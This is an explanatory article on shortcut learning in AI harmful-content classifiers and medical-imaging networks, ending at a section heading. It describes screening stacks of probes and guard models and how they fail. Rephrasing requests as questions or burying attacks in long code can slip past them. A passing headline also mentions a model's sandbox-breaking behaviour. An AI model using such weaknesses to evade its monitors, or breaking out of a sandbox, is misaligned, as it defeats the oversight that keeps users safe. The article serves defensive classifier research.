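# Shortcut Learning in Harmful-Content Classifiers and Training with Matched Benign Examples

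## What is shortcut learning, and why are harmful-content classifiers prone to it?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that reads a message to or from an AI system and estimates whether it is harmful, for instance because it asks for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers train it on examples labeled "harmful" (positives) or "benign" (negatives). Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible, but does not give it a definition of harm. If the harmful examples are also longer than the benign ones, or come from a different website, then length or origin may predict the label as reliably as harm does. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property developers want to detect. Shortcut learning happens when a classifier comes to depend on a shortcut.

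A classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers pick a threshold, and the classifier flags whatever scores above it. Recall is the share of positives that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so the classifier misses fewer attacks but blocks more customers. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All of these figures depend on the examples used to measure them, so a recall of 99% on one collection of attacks implies little about recall on another collection in which the attacks look different.

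### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many separate failures of machine learning under the term "shortcut learning". It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In its simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures: the object's outline, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would naturally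 use the outline, but nothing in the training pictures shows that it is the intended rule.

The usual way of testing a classifier cannot distinguish these rules. Developers split one dataset at random, train on one part and measure performance on the other. This reveals overfitting, where a classifier has fitted accidents of its particular training examples and fails on new ones from the same source, but it does not reveal a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same regularities, intended or not, in both parts. In Geirhos and colleagues' scheme, a shortcut works on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, and fails only on data from a different one. Such a difference between the training data and the data a classifier meets in use is called a distribution shift.

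Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in its questioner's posture and face, and that it hardly ever answered correctly when it could not see the questioner. Image classifiers have failed in a similar way. Some recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches, and detectors of pneumonia and COVID-19 picked up on signs of the hospital or dataset that a scan came from. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much, because cows stand on grass in large photo collections as well as small ones. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

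In text, a shortcut may be a single word. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that current safeguard models often rely on keywords that correlate with the training labels, and that their performance drops when the distribution of those keywords changes. Other shortcuts are structural artefacts, which are features of an example's form, such as its length, formatting, phrasing or position in a conversation. Still others are source artefacts, which reveal where someone collected the example or how a program generated it, for instance through one language model's stock phrases.

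Harm is harder to define than the outline of a star, because nobody can write down the intended rule in full. The same question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to repair it. Geirhos and colleagues observe that people use machine learning for complex problems because the intended solution is hard to define formally. Developers therefore define it largely through the examples they choose.

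### Screening systems in 2026

Three classifier designs are commonly used alongside language models. One is the fine-tuned text classifier, which starts from a language network, often a small one such as Google's BERT, that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. Developers replace the network's last layer with one that outputs a score for each label, then continue training on labelled examples.

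A guard model is a language model, like a chatbot, trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe. There is no sharp line between guard models and smaller text classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned a guard model from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. It reads the user's request and, while the main model writes its answer, keeps checking that answer in the context of the request. The researchers set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

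An activation probe does not read the text at all. As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers, its activations, and the probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In the simplest version it computes

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights of the same length, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. One might hope that a probe comes closer to the meaning of a request than a reader of the surface text does. But activations carry information about phrasing and formatting as well as meaning, and a probe learns its weights from the same kind of labelled data. Anthropic researchers, for example, trained probes with the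 synthetic data pipeline that the company had built for its guard models. Any shortcut in that data is available to both.

Companies now chain these designs together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a general-access model, describes one such arrangement. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation, and on most interfaces an older model answers the blocked request. The successor, Fable 5.2, triggered about 55% fewer blocks in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that its findings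 informed the probes that now screen user-facing versions of Gemini for cyber misuse. OpenAI has described monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity by its Astra model, which is also trained to refuse. Developers also build classifiers against prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to try to make the system follow someone other than its user.

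The overall error rates of such systems can be very low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate is an average over all of those queries, most of which look nothing like an attack.

An obvious mistake doesn't prove that a classifier has learned a shortcut, either, because the term applies only where the learned rule departs from the intended one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the day after Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a journalist typed in "What is protein?" and the filters switched him to a weaker model. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries at launch, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, so even if the classifier was reacting to a topic word,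 it was doing roughly what its developers wanted. They later rewrote the rules to allow benign uses, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

### Where the training examples come from

Benign messages are easy to get, since companies with chatbots can have millions of them and public collections exist. Harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, and the most serious kinds are even rarer. Developers therefore make a special effort to obtain harmful examples, from experts or a generator, but take many of their benign examples from whatever data is readily available.

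Kramár and colleagues document this in detail. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the study's short attack prompts. The ordinary benign prompts came from random samples of coding and chat traffic, with personal information removed, and from datasets that Google had assembled for training Gemini. Prompts that experts pick to represent attacks are likely to be brief, complete and on topic, while real traffic contains pasted error messages, half-sentences and follow-up questions. A classifier could use these differences to separate many of the attack prompts from the benign ones without learning what makes a prompt an attack.

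To guard against this, the team added hard negatives, which are benign examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened or a request to check code for vulnerabilities. The same kind of expert curated both these and the harmful examples, which removes one difference between their sources. For multi-turn conversations, the team generated attacks that begin innocently and escalate, along with benign conversations that develop similarly but never turn malicious. Hard negatives make the two classes more alike, but general resemblance does not guarantee that each feature, such as length or the use of commands, appears under both labels.

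A classifier can treat the two sorts of benign prompt very differently. The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that they instructed to do the same job without special training, the figures were 0.3% and 14.1%. These gaps may reflect shortcuts, or may arise simply because hard negatives are hard. Either way, they had little influence on the choice of threshold, because the researchers used an error measure that gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false-positive rate on hard negatives. That is a reasonable priority for a product that must seldom bother ordinary users, but it means that a classifier can get a good headline score while making many errors on the prompts most likely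 to expose a shortcut.

The probes also failed in a way that can be explained without a shortcut. The simplest probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks that the researchers embedded in very long stretches of code. A few harmful lines hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Failure under distribution shift is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but further tests are needed to show whether there is one.

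Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from synthetic data. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what its models may and may not help with, and has a language model generate training examples from it. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain controlled chemicals. Using one generator for both classes removes the most obvious differences that come from using separate sources. But the generator gets different instructions for each class, and any stylistic habit that goes with one set of instructions becomes a cue the classifier can use to tell the classes apart.

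Later processing can also introduce cues. For the cyber classifiers of Fable 5.1, Anthropic sourced a dataset of harmful exchanges and augmented it to mimic the jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) that most concerned the company. It also added attacks from automated red-teamers and weighted the data towards long-running agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself. Each of these changes makes the harmful examples more realistic, but would also create a structural artefact if the benign examples were not changed in a corresponding way. For example, if only the harmful examples were weighted towards long agentic tasks, a long agentic transcript would itself be a sign of harm.

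### A worked example with two cues

A small calculation shows how a difference between data sources can dominate a classifier's predictions. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Of the harmful prompts, 95% are imperatives ("write", "list", "give me"), because the people who wrote them usually phrased them as direct requests. Only 5% of the benign prompts, which come from everyday conversations, are imperatives. The classifier can also use a content cue, a sign of what the prompt is about, which indicates the correct label for 90% of the prompts in each class. Within each class, the two cues are independent.

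Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine them. Each cue contributes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among harmful prompts to its frequency among benign ones. Imperative form contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and any other form contributes −2.94. A content cue that points to harm contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and one that points the other way contributes −2.20. Because the classes are equal in size, the sum of these contributions, s, is the log-odds of harm with no further term, and the probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^−s). A logistic classifier trained on enough of this data will learn these weights.

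| Form | Content cue | Log-odds | Probability of harm | Share of harmful prompts | Share of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Harmful | 5.14 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 0.5% |
| Imperative | Benign | 0.75 | 68% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Other | Harmful | −0.75 | 32% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Other | Benign | −5.14 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 85.5% |

Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the classifier follows the form cue whenever the two cues disagree, and the content cue changes only its confidence. For example, a request to write a birthday poem is benign and its content looks benign, but it is an imperative, so the classifier puts the probability of harm at 68%, above the 50% threshold, and flags it. A harmful request phrased as a polite question gets 32% and passes.

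Standard evaluation shows no problem. The classifier is 95% accurate on the training data and on any random split of it, whereas a rule that used content alone would reach 90%. The 68% figure is also correct for this dataset, since 68% of its imperatives with benign-looking content are harmful. But when the classifier is used among people who phrase things as they please, half of each class is imperative, and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. A classifier that relied on content would still be right 90% of the time.

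Even before the shift, the classifier flagged every benign imperative in the training data and missed every harmful prompt that wasn't phrased as an imperative. These prompts made up only 5% of each class, so the overall false-positive rate was 5% and recall was 95%.

The problem is only faintly visible in other summary figures. Suppose the developer raises the threshold to 0.9 to stop the complaints about birthday poems. The classifier then flags a prompt only when both cues point to harm. After the shift, its false-positive rate is a tolerable 5%, but its recall is 45%, and users do not complain about the attacks it misses. AUROC drops from 0.99 to 0.70, which is still well above chance because the score reflects the content cue, even though that cue does not affect verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier's weight on form depends on how rare imperatives are among the benign training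 examples. Developers can try to reduce that weight by adding matched distractors, which are benign training examples built to share the incidental features of a positive.

### Why training can favour the simpler cue

In this example, the classifier relied on form because form predicted the label better than content did. Experiments and theory from 2018 to 2020 indicate that neural networks can learn a shortcut even when content predicts the label equally well.

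Some of that work concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on datasets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly, but one was much simpler than the rest, for example because a single straight cut along it separated the classes. The researchers then scrambled one group of features at a time to see which ones the trained network used. In a test with 249 complex features and one simple one, scrambling all 249 left the network's AUROC at 1.0, while scrambling the simple one lowered it to 0.5, the level of chance. The network relied on the simple feature alone, even though it had the capacity to use them all.

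The other strand explains how learning one feature can stop the learning of others. Classifiers commonly learn by gradient descent on the logistic (or cross-entropy) loss. For each training example, this procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable, by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier already gives that label. At the start p is about 0.5. Once a quickly learned cue has raised p to 0.99, the adjustment is a fiftieth of its original size, for the weights on content as well as those on form. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. To demonstrate it, the researchers used photographs of cats and dogs, brightening every dog and darkening every cat. The network's performance on unaltered test photographs showed that learning brightness had hindered its learning of other features.

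If two cues both match the label perfectly, but the input encodes one three times as strongly as the other, a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero will increase the stronger cue's weight three times as fast. That weight also multiplies an input three times as large, so the stronger cue contributes nine times as much to the score. If the cues later disagree, the classifier's prediction will match the stronger one.

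Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formalized this in *Gradient Starvation*. By their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens whenever two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples in a certain way. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly, with two classes and two features. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When a straight line could not quite separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone sufficed by a narrow margin, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not change this, nor did several standard remedies against overfitting. They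 note that starvation is useful when the test data share the dominant feature, because it keeps a network from fitting weaker features that may be accidental.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to modern guard models. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. They defined features rigorously and established the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. A guard model starts as a language model that has already learned much about what sentences mean, so content may be less "complex" for it than for a network trained from scratch. The keyword dependence that Tasawong and colleagues found suggests that pretraining does not remove the problem.

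*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when more data would move a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex feature. It treats learning as compression, in which the best rule minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the information still needed to recover the labels. The learner therefore adopts the complex feature only when the bits saved on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe the rule. In the two-cue example, recording a label takes about 0.29 bits per prompt if the prompt's form is known, and about 0.17 if both form and content are known. If describing the content rule takes 10,000 bits, adding it shortens the total only beyond roughly 87,000 examples. Even then, the classifier gives form a weight of 2.94 and content a weight of 2.20, so form still decides the verdict when the two conflict.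 If form predicted the label perfectly, adding content would save no bits on the labels, however large the dataset.

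## What did medical imaging show about source and equipment artefacts?

A chest X-ray carries traces of the machine that took it, the technician who positioned the patient and the software that stored the file. If one hospital sees many more sick patients than another, those traces predict the diagnosis, and a classifier can learn these source artefacts. This is easier to study in medicine than in text because hospitals record which scanner took each image and anatomy limits where the signs of a disease can appear.

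### Pneumonia and the hospital an image came from

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labelling software used there also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

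The team trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, on one or both of the larger collections. They tested it on new patients from the training hospitals (internal testing) and on patients from elsewhere (external testing). The figures are AUROCs.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
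| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the jointly trained network did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone, so its score of 0.931 is not good evidence that more data helped. The rest of the score came from pairs in which the positive was from one hospital and the negative from the other, which the network could rank by hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using the lungs at all, scored 0.861 on the same test.

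The joint network also did best in Indiana, so pooling the data did no visible harm there. But the Indiana collection had only 39 positives, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The source artefact clearly inflated the internal score, which was far higher than the network's score elsewhere.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have helped much. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

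A single hospital can also contain more than one source of images. At Mount Sinai, a network classified 6,254 portable scans as coming from the inpatient wards or the emergency department without an error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

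To test whether the network used such differences, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between cohorts.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
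| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A rule that uses only the hospital to predict the label has an AUROC of (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the share of positives that come from the high-rate hospital and b is the share of negatives that come from it. In the most uneven cohorts, a is 990/1,000 = 0.99 and b is 9,010/19,000 = 0.47, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. That is slightly higher than the network's AUROC from the images in the balanced cohort. When the two hospitals have equal rates, a and b are both 0.5, and the rule does no better than chance.

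Training on the balanced cohort is a form of matching on one variable, the hospital. Each hospital contributed positives and negatives in the same proportion, so a hospital's traces no longer predicted the label. The internal score fell, and the gap between internal and external performance almost disappeared. The evidence that balancing also improved performance in Indiana is weaker. The balanced network did best there, but its confidence interval (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps that of the worst network (0.552 to 0.730).

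### COVID-19 detectors and the near-worst case

In the pneumonia data, the hospital was a strong but imperfect cue. In the data for many early COVID-19 detectors, an image's source predicted its label perfectly, because developers took all the positives from one source and all the negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positives from a public repository of images collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negatives from NIH.

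They call this near worst-case confounding. Any systematic difference between the sources, whether in cropping, lettering or posture, matches the label in every image, so no training example penalises a classifier for using it. In the earlier two-cue example, such a cue would have infinite log-odds. Such confounding also rules out a popular family of remedies that train a network to discard information about the source, because when source and label coincide, the network would discard information about the label too.

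DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset that seemed safer because its 1,596 positives and 96,270 negatives came from the same Spanish region and the same research team had published both. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. Internal AUROCs were above 0.99 for both, but external AUROCs were only 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other, a loss of about half the performance above chance. The shared region and research team did not prevent this drop, perhaps because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years.

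A drop like this can have other causes, such as the complexity of the networks, but simpler networks did not generalise better. The journal figures may also have shown obvious disease, while some patients in the Spanish data may have had a positive laboratory test and normal-looking lungs. The gap remained after the team relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

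To find the cues, the researchers computed saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the classifier's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left/right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges or the outline of the heart. They also trained a pair of networks to turn negatives into convincing positives and back again, so that the changes would show which features separate the two classes. The networks clouded or cleared the lungs, as real disease would, but they also added and removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the translated images the opposite label.

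The researchers then tested individual cues by editing images directly. In one test, they swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-19-negative image and a positive one. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%, so the marker had a strong effect but was not the only cue. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

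DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. The difference in posture between positive and negative cases recurred in both datasets. Even the external scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore partly reflect shortcuts.

A cruder test is to hide the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) trained networks to label images from COVIDx as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. In this popular public collection, the COVID-19 images again came from a different source than the rest. One network, a ResNet-50, was 93.3% accurate on whole images and 92.7% accurate after the researchers cut out the lungs. Because a network might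 still infer something from the outline of the missing lungs, they also blanked out a rectangle around each lung. Accuracy was still 89.7%, compared with a third for random guessing.

Sadre and colleagues retrained the network for each version of the images, so their result shows only that the area outside the lungs contained enough information to predict the labels. To establish whether the original network used that information, they would have had to hide the lungs in the images given to a network already trained on whole images.

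### What survived clean-up

One obvious way to deal with misleading markers and borders is to remove them. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) went further than most. Many earlier studies had compared adults with COVID-19 to children aged one to five with other kinds of pneumonia, so a network could tell the two groups apart by the size of the rib cage. Ben Ahmed and colleagues avoided the children's images, as well as images copied from publications, whose processing nobody could trace. They used only frontal views, converted all files to one format and cropped each image to the lungs, which removed most of the dates, letters and arrows.

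A network trained on positives from a German hospital and negatives from NIH had an AUROC of 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. The second score is worse than chance, so on the features the network had learned, the new positives looked more like the training negatives than the new negatives did. When both classes of training images came from the same Spanish region, the AUROC was 0.96 on new images from the training sources and 0.63 on images from other sources.

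The clean-up removed the cues the researchers could identify, but each label still came from a single source, so any remaining difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned the first network on 80 positives from one new source and 80 negatives from another, which improved its accuracy on those sources. But each new source also supplied only one label, so the network may have learned the artefacts of two more sources. The researchers say they have not yet shown that it learned anything medically relevant.

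Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, identified contrast and sharpness as cues that cropping cannot remove, because they affect every pixel. Both depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's processing. The team took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, divided them at random and altered the contrast of one half. A network trained to separate the halves could learn only contrast, since no image showed disease. They trained a second network to detect sharpness in the same way.

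The researchers then tested each detector on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months. To pass, a detector needed an AUROC near 0.5 on the original images and a perfect score once the researchers had added the artefact to one class. On COVIDx, the sharpness detector that passed separated COVID-19 positives from negatives with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector did so with 0.81, although neither had been trained to recognise the disease. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56.

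Zhang and colleagues also trained a COVID-19 classifier on each of two collections of similar size.

| Trained on | Internal AUROC | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-centre collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who looked only at internal scores would have picked the wrong classifier. The comparison does not isolate the effects of contrast and sharpness, because the two collections also differed in their patients and probably in other source artefacts. It still supports collecting images with both labels from the same hospitals in the same period, as the Henry Ford team did. Cropping the images afterwards cannot achieve this.

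The contrast detector also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones almost completely, although the synthetic images looked realistic to people. Developers who generate one class and collect the other can therefore create a source artefact that they cannot see.

### Hip fractures and matched test cohorts

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a classifier's performance would remain after removing other recorded differences between cases with and without fractures. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients, and 3% of the radiographs showed a fracture.

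They first tested what a network could predict from the image. Besides fracture, they tried five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital-process variables, including the scanner, its manufacturer, the department, the date, the technician, the radiation dose and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. The network predicted all of them better than chance, with an AUROC of 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture.

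Of these 19 variables, 15 were also significantly associated with fracture. The hospital-process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding image features did not improve on this. The circumstances of a scan reflect what staff already suspect. For example, someone who arrives after a fall may go to a different department and be scanned on a different machine than someone with chronic pain.

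The researchers then built case-control cohorts, which epidemiologists use to compare people who have a condition (cases) with similar people who do not (controls). They kept all 207 fracture images in the test set as cases. For the matched cohorts, they matched cases to the closest unused controls by Gower's dissimilarity, which averages the differences across a list of variables and can combine numbers, such as age, with categories, such as scanner model. They matched on more variables in each successive cohort.

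| Test cohort | Matched variables | Images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | None | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random controls | None | 416 | 0.77 |
| Demographics | Age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Patient | All five patient traits | 416 | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital process | Patient traits and hospital-process variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random cohort shows that shrinking the test set and raising the share of fractures to half did not affect the classifier's performance. Matching on age and sex, which a careful developer might have considered sufficient, made almost no difference. When the cohort was matched on the full list of variables, the classifier did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had been predicting fracture indirectly, from information about the patient and the process of care.

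The team matched only the test cohorts. The training data kept all their natural associations, and the classifier was not retrained on matched cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that matching can expose a shortcut, but not that it can remove one.

The classifier's design probably made it more dependent on the scanner. The team shrank each radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels, which can blur a fine fracture line. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned the image into 2,048 numbers, and the researchers compressed these into the ten combinations that varied most between images. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so the final classifier received plenty of information about the scanner and perhaps little about the bone. Over-matching is also a risk, because controls can share so much with cases that genuine signs of disease disappear from the comparison.

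A second classifier, trained by Gale and colleagues at an Australian hospital, passed the same kind of test, with an AUROC of 0.99 on both random and fully matched cohorts. They had about twice as many training images as the first group, a fracture rate of 12%, partly hand-checked labels, and a separate network that cropped each image to the hip joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Fewer variables were available for matching, so the test was easier to pass. Still, the result suggests that a classifier given enough examples that show the target clearly need not rely on the circumstances of the scan.

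### Chest drains, skin markings and newer models

Some shortcuts are by-products of treatment. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed. As Zech and colleagues pointed out, it might miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Surgical ink markings are the equivalent in skin images, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists them among the features known to induce shortcut learning.

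Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network whose AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from images and medical reports, they found AUROCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The smaller gap is weak evidence of improvement, because a drain cannot affect the ranking within a group of images that all have drains. A classifier could raise the score of every image with a drain by the same large amount and still show no gap. The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had marked 46% of the negatives as having drains, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

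Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set in which 75% of positives had a drain and 75% of negatives had none, a weaker association than the 95% in the two-cue example. Their DenseNet had an AUROC of 0.995 when the test positives had drains and the negatives did not. When only the negatives had drains, its AUROC was 0.226. In about 77% of pairs, it ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain.

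Newer foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections for use in many tasks, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Kina and Petersen trained small classifiers on the fixed features of two medical foundation models. The classifiers scored 0.89 and 0.90 when the presence of a drain matched the presence of disease, and 0.57 and 0.64 when it did not. Retraining only the DenseNet's last layer, on a small set with balanced drains, raised its score on the reversed test from 0.23 to 0.45. Adjusting its outputs separately for images with and without drains raised that test score to 0.73, so the network's features already contained information about the disease. That adjustment works only if the system is told whether a drain is present.

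In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for eight foundation models. Chest tubes were present in 74% of their positives and 11% of their negatives, and an analysis of small pneumothoraces showed that the models used the tubes as a shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a single finding to a normal chest X-ray. In every model tested, adding one finding also changed the predicted probability of the others. The researchers consider this likely evidence of shortcuts, though an edit may also alter more than intended.

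Source artefacts also persist in foundation-model features. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that, in one collection of chest X-rays, a simple classifier using these features identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 86% accuracy and the institution from 37 options almost half the time.

Pathology models, which analyse images of stained tissue, have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong cancer from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 models in which none was fully robust, although models with more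 training data tended to do better. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for each centre did not eliminate the loss of performance.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that a model can encode an image's source without relying on it. In one experiment it describes, most of the hospital information was removed from a pathology model's features. The AUROC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review also warns that such removal can discard real signal, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their equipment. What a model encodes is still at least a useful warning, since *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that models whose features reflected biology more than tissue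 preparation or scanning lost less performance to shortcuts.

Developers still merge public COVID-19 collections. Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, combined four, applied the same resizing and contrast normalisation to all, and left tests for specific shortcuts to future work. Their classifier was 96.8% accurate on held-out public images and 93.7% accurate on 320 images from a Kuwaiti hospital and its affiliated clinics. The small drop is encouraging because all three classes in the Kuwaiti data came from the same institutions, so a classifier that only recognised the public collections should have done badly there. The classifier could still be using cues that recur across hospitals, such as the posture of very ill patients.

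### What carries over to text

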